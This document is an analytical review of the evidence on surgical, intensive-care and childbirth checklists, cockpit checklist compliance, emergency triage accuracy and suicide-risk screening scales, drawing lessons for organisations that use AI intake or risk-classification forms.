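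In February, the Society of Hospital Medicine post *Checklists (The Sequel), 5 Million Lives, and the Magic of Measurable Results* (2009) already mentioned suspicions of a Hawthorne effect. It predicted that the checklist would work elsewhere, though perhaps not quite as well. By then, advisers were meeting about extending the Michigan programme to ten more states.

There was a decent case for moving quickly, because the checklist cost little, hospitals could introduce it within a month, and even half the reported benefit would have saved many lives. But the national order covered only part of the programme that the hospitals in the study had received.

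The National Patient Safety Agency's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2009), an alert updated on 26 January, gave hospitals until 1 February 2010 to name an executive and a clinical lead, complete the checklist for every surgical patient, and have a registered member of the team record its use in the patient's notes. The alert did not require hospitals to measure their complications beforehand or to tell teams where their care fell short. The entry in the notes was the proof of compliance, and a team could make it even if no one had read the questions aloud.

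## Large replications and randomised trials

After these before-and-after studies, researchers tested checklists on far more patients, sometimes assigning the checklists at random. Several of these tests found no statistically detectable effect on the outcome they were designed to measure.

A null result can mean the checklist has no effect, or that its effect is too small for the study to detect. It can also mean staff never really used the checklist, so the study tested only the instruction to use it. A hospital could reasonably drop a checklist that has no effect, but it wouldn't be reasonable to drop one because of a study in which staff hadn't tried it.

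A confidence interval helps distinguish "no effect" from "too small to detect" because it shows the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data. Suppose a company records 40 AI incidents in the year before introducing an intake form and 34 in the year after (invented numbers). Incidents fell by 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 46% to a rise of 34%. The form might have prevented nearly half of the incidents or none of them. Few organisations record enough incidents to get a much narrower interval, so the medical studies, with their thousands of patients, are worth examining closely.

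The interval does not show whether staff used the checklist. Someone has to observe them to find out, but several of the largest studies relied on hospitals' own reports.

### Ontario

The government of Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report publicly on their use of the surgical checklist from July 2010. Urbach and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, they compared a three-month period ending three months before the hospital introduced the checklist with one starting three months after. The administrative records covered 109,341 operations in the earlier periods and 106,370 in the later ones.

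After adjustment for differences between patients, the share of patients who died in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%. The odds ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and for events this rare, 0.91 means about 9% fewer deaths. The complication rate fell only slightly, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

None of the 101 hospitals had a statistically significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more; chance alone would produce two or three of each. Any of those six could have published an encouraging study of its own results.

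The interval allows for a reduction in deaths of up to 20%, but not for one close to the WHO study's, which was nearly half. Even the fall that Urbach and colleagues observed comes to about 64 fewer deaths over three months, which would be a large benefit from a few minutes' reading per operation if the checklist caused it. But they pointed out that surgical outcomes tend to improve over time anyway, so the checklist may have caused only part of the fall, or none of it.

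### The dispute over Ontario

In the debate *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had helped produce the WHO result, argued that the Ontario analysis came too soon after the checklist's introduction and included mostly outpatient procedures, such as eye surgery and arthroscopy. David Urbach, who led the Ontario study, and Justin Dimick took the other side.

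The complaint about timing is fairly weak. Ontario's hospitals had at least as long to get used to the checklist as those in the WHO study. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter intervals and got similar results. A ministry's order might take longer to change habits than a project that hospitals volunteer for, but settling that would require data from later years.

Day cases made up 61% of the operations. Very few of these patients die, so a checklist can't save many of them, and they have little influence on the odds ratio for deaths. The published rates imply that more than 90% of the deaths were among inpatients, whose death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%. Removing the day cases would have raised the absolute death rates without changing the relative effect much.

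Urbach and colleagues anticipated the objection that day cases had masked a large benefit to high-risk patients, and reported that these patients had no significant benefit either. This is good evidence against a large benefit, but it does little to show that the checklist has no effect. Deaths after emergency surgery fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, a relative fall of about 9%, almost the same as for all patients. A subgroup contains fewer deaths than the whole study, so an effect too small to detect in all patients was unlikely to be significant in the subgroup.

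Urbach and colleagues accepted that poor adherence to the checklist by surgical teams might explain their result. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98% afterwards. Almost all of the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% in the first half of 2013. For these figures, a coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, determined whether the team had completed the list. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had an educational programme or special effort to introduce the checklist, but the province did not require team training.

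The hospitals may therefore not have really implemented the checklist, despite their near-perfect records. The study is still relevant to governments because it measured what happened when a province told every hospital to use a checklist and checked mainly whether they reported doing so. The benefit was small at best. A government that orders every agency to complete an AI intake form, and then counts the completed forms, is taking a similar risk.

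Two of the objections to the first Ontario study do not apply to a second. *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario* (O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016) compared matching 12-month periods before and after public reporting began. It covered 14,458 children's operations before and 14,314 after, at 116 hospitals, and fewer than 8% were day surgery. The share of children who died or had a complication was 4.08% before and 4.12% after, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.14).

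This comes close to showing that the checklist had no effect on complications, since the interval excludes a reduction of more than about 10%. There were too few deaths to judge any effect on mortality, with one in the first period and none in the second. O'Leary and colleagues suggested that where serious complications are already rare, a checklist may have few left to prevent. Some Ontario hospitals also introduced the checklist as early as 2008, so the "before" year probably includes children whose surgical teams were already using it, which could hide a benefit.

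### England's attempt to match Michigan

England's National Patient Safety Agency tried to reproduce the Michigan programme against catheter infections. *'Matching Michigan'*, by Bion, Richardson and colleagues, describes how intensive care units joined in four successive groups. Of the country's 223 units, 215 supplied data, covering 438,887 catheter-days. In adult units, the mean infection rate fell 60% over 20 months, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, close to Michigan's final rate of 1.4.

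A simple before-and-after study would have credited the programme with all of this. Because the groups joined at different times, the researchers could also look at units that were still waiting. *Explaining Matching Michigan* reports that infections in those units were falling at the same rate. Infections picked up before intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel. Bion and colleagues also found that the decline did not speed up after staff attended the training, and concluded that it was probably part of a general improvement in English hospitals.

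The null result concerns what the programme added to existing efforts, and doesn't show that clean hands and sterile barriers fail to prevent infections. The Department of Health had promoted much the same practices since 2007, two years before the programme began, so the waiting units had already received a good part of the treatment. England's adult units also started with less than half of Michigan's initial infection rate.

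The programme may not have added much because it changed little on the wards. Researchers spent about 910 hours observing intensive care units and interviewed 98 of their staff. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one transformed its practices, five strengthened existing efforts and 11 made little change. Michigan's teams came to see infections as a shared problem, but English teams did not meet again after their two training events, and few people joined the follow-up teleconferences. Some doctors and nurses resented the programme as one more order from the government and feared that officials would use their data to shame them.

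Other studies suggest that the Michigan programme itself had an effect. According to *Explaining Matching Michigan*, a randomised trial in other American hospitals found that infections fell faster with the programme than without it. Another comparison found that deaths in hospital fell in 95 Michigan hospitals relative to 364 in the surrounding region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. A programme can therefore work in one place and produce no detectable extra improvement in another that copies most of its written parts.

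### Better practice without fewer deaths

The BetterBirth trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, avoided many of these problems. It tested the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist, which reminds birth attendants of 28 practices such as washing their hands and checking the mother's blood pressure. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues reported the trial in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (2017). They matched 120 public health centres into 60 pairs and randomly assigned one centre in each pair to receive the checklist and eight months of coaching, while the other continued as usual.

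The coaches made an average of 42 of the 43 planned visits to each centre. The researchers enrolled 157,689 women and learned what had happened to 99.7% of them and their babies a week after the birth. Most of this information came from call-centre staff, who did not know which centres had the checklist. Gawande was one of the researchers, so hostility towards checklists cannot explain the trial's null result.

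In 15 of the pairs, independent observers watched birth attendants at work. After two months of coaching, attendants in the checklist centres carried out 73% of 18 measured practices, compared with 42% in the other centres. The gap had narrowed to 62% against 44% by month 12, four months after the coaching ended. The main outcome was a stillbirth, the death of the mother or baby within a week, or a severe complication for the mother. Yet this hardly differed between the groups, occurring in 15.1% of births in the checklist centres and 15.3% in the others (relative risk 0.99, interval 0.83 to 1.18).

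Outside observers could see a difference in how staff worked, but staff had implemented only part of the programme. They used the checklist at 57% of admissions at two months and at only 17% at 12 months. Proper hand hygiene reached just 35%. Attendants measured blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulphate, the drug that prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure. The same problem arises when an AI review flags a system but leaves it unchanged.

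The coaches supplied no medicines, equipment or clinical training. Semrau and colleagues named other possible barriers, including the mothers' underlying health and the quality of care at the hospitals that received the most difficult cases. They rejected the idea that the practices are worthless, because separate evidence supports each one. That is reasonable, but it means that a programme can fail even when each step on its list is effective.

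The trial was less precise than its size suggests, because women who give birth in the same centre share its staff, supplies and often its problems. The 157,689 women in 120 centres therefore provide much less information than the same number of unrelated patients. The researchers had hoped to detect a 15% reduction, and the confidence interval still includes a reduction of that size. For this outcome, the trial does exclude a reduction of a third like the one in the WHO surgical study.

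Delaney, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Unpacking the null*, searched the data for places where the programme might have worked. The only candidate they found was centres with fewer than 95 births a month, where their model estimated 17 deaths of babies per 1,000 births with the programme and 38 without it. Attendants in quieter centres may have had time to learn new practices, or the coaches may have found it easier to win over a small staff.

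This would matter a great deal if true, but the evidence is weak. The estimate covers only the months of intensive coaching and leaves out women and babies whom staff sent to other hospitals. The difference disappeared once the coaching became less frequent. The researchers chose the analysis after they knew the main result. They used a stricter significance threshold to allow for this, but a new trial in small centres would be a much better test.

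Brazilian researchers had reached a similar result in intensive care. In the CHECKLIST-ICU trial, published in 2016, Cavalcanti and colleagues randomly assigned 118 units either to continue usual care or to use a checklist on daily rounds, set goals for each patient and prompt doctors to follow them up. Among the 6,761 patients, 32.9% of those in the checklist units died in hospital, compared with 34.8% of those in the other units. After adjustment, the odds ratio for death was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.26. Some care improved. For example, doctors used heavy sedation and catheters less often. The interval includes both a worthwhile reduction in deaths and a harmful increase, so it is more accurate to say that any effect on deaths was too small for the trial to detect than that there was none.

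### The randomised trial in Norway

The best evidence in favour of the surgical checklist comes from Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They ran a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups start using the checklist one after another, in random order, until all of them have it. The groups were five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals, one with 1,100 beds and the other with 300.

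At most points in such a trial, some groups have the checklist and others are still waiting. If care is improving everywhere, the waiting groups should improve too, so the researchers can separate that trend from the checklist's effect. Matching Michigan also staggered its rollout but did not randomise the order. A randomised rollout also suits organisations that want everyone to have the new tool eventually. A company could introduce an AI intake form in one department at a time, in random order, at little extra cost.

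*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety* (De Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) summarises the Norwegian results. Across 4,475 operations, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, pneumonia from 3.7% to 1.9%, and unplanned returns to the operating theatre from 1.7% to 0.6%. The fall in deaths, from 1.6% to 1.0%, was not statistically significant.

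The study was almost certainly too small to detect an effect on deaths. If the two groups were about equal in size, the rates correspond to roughly 36 deaths without the checklist and 22 with it. With so few deaths, even a real reduction of more than a third could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

The fall in complications is harder to judge because the researchers left out 25.6% of the operations in the checklist phase for non-compliance with the checklist. Most trials analyse every patient in the group they were assigned to, whatever happened afterwards, because leaving patients out can make the comparison unfair. For example, a team may skip the checklist because a patient is bleeding heavily, and leaving that patient out makes the checklist group look healthier.

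If the excluded patients had complications as often as patients without the checklist, the complication rate for the whole checklist group would have been about 13.7%, a reduction of about 31% instead of 42%. About 44% of the excluded patients would have had to develop complications to remove the benefit entirely. The exclusions therefore probably exaggerated the effect, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

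The trial had other weaknesses. The checklist group included more emergency operations, which usually have more complications, so the checklist should have looked worse than it was. But staff knew when they were using it and had attended lectures about it, which may have made it look better. With only five specialties, random order could not guarantee a fair comparison. Still, the trial is evidence of a benefit in a rich country, and its design was stronger than that of the Ontario study.

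De Jager and colleagues also describe a trial in an Indian hospital that randomly assigned 700 individual patients. Deaths fell significantly, from 10% without the checklist to 5.7% with it, but the overall complication rate did not change significantly (52% and 46%). The same teams treated both groups, so habits they learned from the checklist may have helped the other patients too, making the checklist's effect look smaller. The teams also knew which group each patient was in, which could have influenced the care they gave.

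### Scotland and the value of support

Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national patient safety programme. Ramsay and colleagues (2019) examined about 6.8 million surgical admissions and found that the hospital death rate fell from 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014. They associated the checklist with a relative reduction of about 37%. Haynes and Gawande cite a fall of 39%, which is the unadjusted relative change between those two years. Haynes also co-wrote the Scottish study.

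Deaths among patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, which is evidence against a general rise in the quality of Scottish hospitals. But other changes in surgery could also have reduced deaths. Over the 14 years, surgeons and anaesthetists improved their techniques, and the national programme promoted more than the checklist. The Scottish result is therefore strong evidence that surgical deaths fell during a well-supported national effort, but weaker evidence that the checklist caused the fall.

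Haynes and Gawande contrast this support with Ontario and give a similar example from South Carolina, where a voluntary programme offered hospitals coaching, team training and help from their peers. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed the programme, with no such change in the state's other hospitals. Urbach and Dimick answer that deaths did not fall detectably across the whole state. The hospitals that finished the programme were keen volunteers and might have improved without it.

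Haynes and Gawande largely accept this point, but reply that even motivated teams need tools. They may well be right, but that is a more modest claim than saying a checklist halves deaths. If only the organisations most able to improve benefit from a checklist, a government cannot expect to get the average benefit by ordering everyone to use one.

One American study gives a rough idea of how much training might contribute. De Jager and colleagues report that adverse events fell from 23.6% to 15.9% after three sessions of team training, and to 8.2% when teams also used the checklist. Half of the fall came with training alone. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 73 operations in that study used the checklist, so the even split could be a coincidence.

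### Why reviews of the same evidence disagree

Qaiser and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of the WHO surgical checklist and reported that deaths fell in 12 of them. De Jager and colleagues had found significant falls in only four of the 18 studies that measured deaths, and a significant rise in one. The reviews disagree partly because the researchers counted differently. Qaiser and colleagues appear to count any fall, including Ontario's change from 0.71% to 0.65%. De Jager and colleagues count only statistically significant falls, so they treat Norway's result for deaths as a failure even though the trial was too small to show whether the checklist reduced deaths.

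De Jager and colleagues also noticed that none of the studies in rich countries had found a significant fall in deaths, while three-quarters of those in developing countries had. (Their search ended in 2015, before the Scottish results.) Hospitals that often miss basic steps presumably have more to gain from a reminder. But the health centres in Uttar Pradesh missed more than half of the basic steps, and a checklist with coaching still did not detectably improve outcomes there. Even where there is much to improve, a checklist is of little use if staff lack the time, medicines or skills to follow it.

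The following table sorts the main studies by design. The last column gives the interpretation that best fits the evidence.

| Study | Size | Finding | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Randomised trials** | | | |
| BetterBirth, India | 120 health centres, 157,689 women | Practice improved; deaths and severe complications 15.1% with the programme, 15.3% without | Partly implemented; no large effect on outcomes |
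| CHECKLIST-ICU, Brazil | 118 units, 6,761 patients | Some care improved; odds ratio for death 1.02 | Any effect on deaths too small to detect |
| Surgical checklist, Norway | 2 hospitals, 4,475 operations | Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%; fall in deaths not significant | Probable benefit, perhaps overstated; too few deaths to judge |
| Surgical checklist, India | 1 hospital, 700 patients | Deaths 5.7% with the checklist, 10% without | Possible benefit in a small trial |
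| **Staggered introduction, not randomised** | | | |
| Matching Michigan, England | 215 intensive care units | Infections fell by 60% in adult units, and as fast in units still waiting | No detectable gain over the existing trend; most observed units changed little |
| **Before-and-after comparisons** | | | |
| Ontario, mostly adults | 101 hospitals, 215,711 operations | Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | Large effect ruled out; small effect or poor use possible |
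| Ontario, children | 116 hospitals, 28,772 operations | Deaths and complications 4.08% before, 4.12% after | Little or no effect on complications; too few deaths to judge |
| **National trend with a non-surgical comparison** | | | |
| Scotland | About 6.8 million surgical admissions | Relative fall in deaths of about 37% | Benefit from a supported programme likely; checklist's share unknown |

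## What observers see when checklists are used

Ontario's near-perfect figures for checklist use came from the hospitals' own records. Observers can test such records by watching people work. They measure fidelity, which is how closely people follow a checklist as its designers intended, and they often find box-ticking, which is marking an item as done without doing it.

Observations of checklists in use show how far to trust a completed form as evidence that somebody did the work, but not whether the checklist prevents harm.

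### Video and records in Copenhagen

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video with medical records for 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital. The hospital's version of the surgical checklist has 28 items in three phases: sign-in before anaesthesia, time-out before the first incision, and sign-out around the end of the operation. Staff can see the checklist only on a computer screen, where a nurse ticks off the items in the patient's electronic record.

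When scoring the videos, the researchers counted an item as done only if at least one staff member addressed it aloud during the correct phase. For some items the exact words didn't matter, so a question about loose teeth counted as a check for airway problems. In the records, any tick counted as done, because the system did not store when the team had dealt with the item.

Averaged across the three phases, staff completed 47% of the items according to the video and 89% according to the records. The published counts for each item imply that the nurse ticked about 24 of the 28 items in a typical operation, while the observers heard about 12.

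A measure that checked only whether the team held each phase at the right time would have hidden most of this gap. By that measure, both the video and the records show 100% compliance for sign-in and time-out. They differ only on sign-out, with 36 of 45 on video and 42 in the records. Yet the average time-out covered less than half of its items.

| Item | Operations in which observers heard it | Operations in which the nurse ticked it |
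|---|---:|---:|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 45 | 39 |
| Procedure, at time-out | 45 | 45 |
| Surgical site, at time-out | 34 | 45 |
| Need for preventive antibiotics | 5 | 31 |
| Team introductions | 3 | 43 |
| Check of the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen | 1 | 36 |
| Patient's position | 0 | 43 |

Some of the items that staff ticked without speaking had been done. Staff had checked the pulse oximeter and the anaesthesia machine but hadn't said so. They also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of sign-out. If all 45 operations got credit for these three items, the average on video would rise from about 12 items to about 15, still far below 24. The ticks for introductions are harder to explain this way, because people have to speak to introduce themselves, though some may have introduced themselves earlier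 in the day.

The ticks also follow a suspicious pattern. In 31 operations, the nurse ticked at least 80% of the sign-in items, including the same 12 of the 15 every time. In the other 14 operations, nurses never ticked five of those 12. On video, no team completed more than 60% of the sign-in items. Nurses most likely ticked items in blocks, out of habit, instead of recording what happened in each operation. An organisation could look for similar blocks of identical answers in its AI intake forms without filming anyone.

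The study is small. It covers mostly planned daytime surgery in one operating room from August to October 2021, and practice there may have changed since. Patients and staff had agreed to be recorded, which could have made teams more careful than usual, although the cameras had been there for almost a year. The study also does not show that the gap harmed anyone. Eight patients returned to hospital within 30 days, and their teams' scores were not very different from the average, but eight patients are too few to draw a conclusion.

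### Observers in other hospitals

Other observers had found similar gaps long before. In Colorado, over 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the surgical checklist. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) then arranged 854 observations in ten of the state's hospitals. The observers were mostly operating-room staff who had no part in the operation and did not tell the team what they were doing, so the teams had little reason to act differently.

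Before the incision, teams confirmed the patient and the procedure in at least 95% of cases. They introduced themselves in 30%, and discussed expected blood loss in 19% and the length of the operation in 16%. Teams completed the items before anaesthesia less often, and three hospitals went through them in 5% of cases or fewer. In 9% of the observations most of the team did not pay attention, and in 4% the observer thought the team was "just going through the motions".

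Biffl and colleagues also cite Pickering and colleagues' British study of 294 operations in five hospitals. Administrative audits put checklist use at 95%, but observers saw active participation in only 73% of operations and heard all the required information in 55%. At an American children's hospital, staff had documented the pre-incision phase in 100% of cases, yet they skipped most of the items or did not carry them out as intended. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, blamed this on how the hospital had introduced the list.

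Staff seem to cover more of a checklist when someone with a stake in the outcome is present. *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged* reports on 484 checklists used before anaesthetising children, of which staff completed only 41% in full. Of the six items that parents would know about, such as allergies and weight, staff covered a median of five with a parent present and two without. Cases without a parent may have differed in other ways, but the difference is large. The people an AI system will affect are almost never present when its owner fills in the intake form.

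Most research on the surgical checklist does not describe how teams completed it. Of the 300 studies in the systematic review *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), 38% gave at least some description. Readers of the other 62% cannot tell whether a team discussed every item or ticked them all afterwards. Among the studies that did describe it, the checklist was more clearly associated with better communication and safety culture than with fewer complications and deaths.

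### The view from the cockpit

Airlines are a harder test of whether practice fixes these problems. US regulations require them to have an approved check procedure for each type of aircraft, and pilots run through checklists several times on every flight. Normally they set the switches from memory first. One pilot then reads out each item, and the other checks it and answers. This provides two safeguards, because the pilots check their memory against the list and also watch each other.

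In *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener describe how airline crews went through checklists without checking properly. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights at a large American airline and interviewed pilots from seven airlines. Some pilots gave the right answer as soon as they heard the item, without looking at the switch, while the colleague reading the list never looked up from it. At night, some took out the card but didn't turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card but left it in its slot and recited the list from memory. Degani and Wiener did not set out to estimate how often these failures happened, so their work is better evidence of how checking fails than of how often it does.

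Degani and Wiener also describe a dispute over how long a checklist should be. If it is supposed to verify that the aircraft is ready, it should arguably include every relevant setting. But pilots may rush a long list or not use it at all, and Degani and Wiener saw crews set the switches as they read long lists, which removed the second check. A short list avoids this, but pilots get no warning about anything it leaves out. The designer of an AI form probably faces the same choice.

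*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports how often crews deviated from prescribed procedures on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, watched from a spare seat in the cockpit and noted every deviation, however minor. He counted 899, of which 391 concerned monitoring, 314 the operation of the aircraft and 194 checklists.

| Checklist deviation | Number |
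|---|---:|
| Setting items while reading the list, instead of setting them first and then checking | 48 |
| Answering without properly looking at the item | 43 |
| Omitting an item, or doing it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 |
| Starting the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Performing the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Failing to call for the checklist | 13 |

Crews averaged about three checklist deviations per flight, though 31 flights had two or fewer and the rest had between 3 and 13. Dismukes and Berman put the rate at probably well under 1% of opportunities, because one airline's checklists contained 197 items, each with several ways to go wrong. Pilots did far better than the surgical teams in Copenhagen, but they were scored differently. A pilot who gave the correct answer without looking would have passed under the Copenhagen rule, which required only that somebody address the item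 aloud at the right time.

Crews corrected only 28 of the 194 checklist deviations. They corrected 10 of the 13 cases in which a pilot forgot to call for a checklist, but only 1 of the 48 in which a pilot merged setting the items and checking them into one step. A missing checklist is much easier to notice than a badly performed one. By the same reasoning, an organisation will find it much easier to chase missing AI forms than to notice careless ones.

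Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the deviations made by a first officer at the controls, but first officers caught only 12.1% of those made by a captain. The first officers may have noticed fewer deviations or been less willing to speak up, but Berman could not tell which.

Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could test how consistent the notes were. Berman used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking, and sometimes missed things while writing. The total is therefore probably too low, and the proportions between types are approximate.

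### How box-ticking happens

None of these researchers watched anyone complete an AI intake form, so what follows about such forms is inference from how the forms work.

Pilots often answered from memory. Dismukes and Berman explain that reading out a familiar list feels slow and laborious, and that a pilot can confuse having set a switch today with having set it on hundreds of earlier flights. One captain looked straight at a switch that was off and still answered "On", perhaps because he expected it to be on. AI forms probably share this problem only in part. A project manager who completes two a year won't fill them in automatically, though a compliance officer who completes dozens might. The greater danger is that the project manager will answer from memory of the original plan without checking what the team has since built.

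In Copenhagen, only the operating-room nurses could tick the items, including those that depended on what the surgeon or the anaesthetist knew. The gynaecologists took part in sign-in in only two of the 45 operations. If the surgeon said nothing about blood loss, the nurse could leave the box empty, interrupt, or assume that all was well. AI intake forms very likely have a worse version of this problem, because one submitter may have to answer on behalf of lawyers, engineers and the staff who will use the system, without being in the room with them as the nurse was. Indiana's form lists several of the people responsible, but that doesn't show that they have read the answers.

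People also neglect items that seem to make no difference. Biffl and colleagues suggest that surgeons may see little point in discussing blood loss before a short, common operation. On 31 flights that Dismukes and Berman analysed in detail, 89% of deviations had no discernible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard. Pilots who skip a check usually find that nothing goes wrong, and their habits can erode without their noticing.

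On an AI form, by contrast, a "yes" can send the system to a full review. But a wrong "no" usually has no visible result, so the owner gets the same false reassurance as the pilot. If any single "yes" flags a system, the remaining answers cannot change its class, so an owner who has ticked one "yes" has little reason to take care over the rest, even though the reviewers may rely on them.

Duplication causes trouble because many people find it difficult to make themselves check something carefully twice within a short time (Berman and Dismukes, 2010, *Designing a Better Error Trap*). One airline's checklist repeated almost everything the pilots had just set from memory, which may be why they merged the two steps. But repetition does not always lead to neglect. The Copenhagen teams confirmed the patient's identity aloud at both sign-in and time-out in all 45 operations, presumably because everyone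 understands the consequences of operating on the wrong person.

AI intake forms probably duplicate other checks, since privacy and security reviews also ask what data a system uses and whom it affects. A busy owner may paste in the earlier answer. The organisation then appears to have two independent checks, but any mistake in the first is repeated in the second. Even in a cockpit, repeated checks can miss the same error. In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus missed a wrongly set pressurisation switch during their preflight procedures and again on two checklists. The pilots lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died.

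## How accurate short screening tools are, and whether screening helps

A triage screen sorts cases, unlike the checklists surgical teams and pilots use, so researchers can study how often it sorts them correctly and whether anyone benefits. Medical researchers have studied both. An accuracy study can show how many cases a screen misses, but not what happens to the ones it catches. A screening trial measures what happens to people, but if it finds no benefit, it often can't show which step failed.

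### Emergency triage

When a patient arrives at an American emergency department, a nurse usually assigns one of five levels of urgency. More than 70% of departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level I (most urgent) to level V. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) checked the nurses' choices in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California.

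The reference standard was the treatment each patient later received. Five emergency physicians and three nurses agreed on lists of treatments and events that mark a patient as critically ill, such as invasive ventilation or admission to intensive care. An algorithm then used the electronic records to determine the triage level each patient should have had. Clinicians who reviewed 200 random records without seeing the algorithm's answers agreed with it 96% of the time.

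By this standard, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They rated 28.9% of patients too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. The second figure is a share of all visits, and few of those patients were critically ill, so it can be low even if nurses underrate many of the critically ill. Of the patients who did need critical treatment, nurses put 65.9% in the top two levels. The other third included people with strokes who needed clot-dissolving drugs and were waiting at level IV.

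Specificity was 83.4%. These figures and the number of patients at each level imply that about 11% of the patients in the top two levels were critically ill. (The article gives a positive predictive value of 3.3, which does not match its own counts.) The figures also imply that nurses placed roughly 55,000 critically ill patients in the lower three levels over five years. Only about one in 80 patients at those levels was critically ill, so a small random check could easily find none of them.

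The index worked better for the most extreme cases. Of the patients who needed life-saving care within an hour of arrival, 86% were in the top two levels, although fewer than half of those were in level I.

The errors were also uneven, so a screen with an acceptable average error rate can still serve some groups badly. The rate at which nurses underrated patients varied threefold between hospitals using the same index. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be underrated, and people taking insulin or a related type of diabetes drug were 30% more likely.

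The reference standard can make the index look either less or more accurate than it was. Some patients got worse after triage in ways no nurse could have foreseen, and this lowers the measured accuracy. Doctors may also order fewer tests and treatments for a patient with a low rating, and a sick patient they never treated would count as correctly rated. Sax and colleagues did not examine whether the underrated patients came to harm. Hospitals have since received a fifth version of the index.

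None of these percentages applies to AI forms. But the nurses missed a third of the critical cases even though they were trained, had the patient in front of them and gained nothing personally from a low rating. An owner screening their own AI system may have none of those advantages. Hospitals also go on to treat the patients they rate as less urgent, so their records eventually show many of the misses, while a company's records of the systems it cleared normally don't.

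### Suicide-risk scales and the base rate

Hospitals also use short scales to judge whether a patient who has self-harmed is likely to do so again. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items* reports that a survey of 32 English hospitals found more than 20 such scales in use. In *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide*, Steeg and colleagues tested four of them on 4,000 episodes of self-harm. Within six months, patients had harmed themselves again after 28% of the episodes, and 18 patients (about 0.5%) had died by suicide.

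| Scale | Sensitivity for repeat self-harm | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manchester Self-Harm Rule | 98% | 15% |
| ReACT Self-Harm Rule | 94% | 23% |
| SAD PERSONS | 24–29% | 76–77% |
| Modified SAD PERSONS | 9–12% | 90% |

The Manchester rule flagged almost all patients, so it caught almost all of those who harmed themselves again but also flagged 85% of those who did not. About 31% of the flagged patients harmed themselves again, barely more than the 28% among all patients. The modified SAD PERSONS scale flagged around a tenth of those who harmed themselves again and around a tenth of those who did not, so it did about as well as picking patients at random.

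Suicide is even harder to predict than repeat self-harm because it is much rarer. If clinicians had a much better scale, with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, about 61% of its flags for repeat self-harm in these patients would be correct. The same scale, used to predict suicide, would catch 14 of the 18 deaths but raise nearly 800 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. To get half of its suicide flags right without missing more deaths, the scale would need a specificity of about 99.6%.

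Carter and colleagues pooled 70 studies of suicide-risk scales in 2017 and found that 5.5% of the people rated as high-risk later died by suicide. The meta-analyses summarised in *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items* found no reliable way to separate people at high risk of suicidal behaviour from those at low risk. In one English study, clinicians' and patients' own judgements predicted repeat self-harm better than the scales.

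A screen with a low positive predictive value can still be useful, but a flag from it can justify only some responses. *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare* presents a newer tool, OxSATS. Its developers accept that most people in its high-risk category will not die by suicide, so they advise that any response to a high score should do no harm to people who didn't need it, and that doctors should not admit patients on the score alone.

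High-risk AI systems are probably much more common than suicides, so a flag is more likely to be correct. If one system in ten is high-risk, a form with the same 80% sensitivity and specificity would be right about 31% of the systems it flagged. That is enough to justify a half-hour conversation with a reviewer, but a six-month freeze would be hard to defend when about two-thirds of the frozen projects were not high-risk.

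### Researchers who exempt their own studies

In these medical examples, a clinician or researcher screens somebody else. Research ethics offers a closer parallel to self-classification. American universities send most research on people to an ethics committee (an institutional review board), but some low-risk studies are exempt. An investigator who wants to start work has much the same reason to answer "exempt" as an AI system's owner has to answer "not high-risk".

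Because of this conflict of interest, the US health department (HHS) recommends against letting investigators exempt their own studies, though its rules do not forbid it. The department accepts that a university could let investigators start work after completing a checklist of easy yes-or-no questions, provided the checklist leads to correct decisions.

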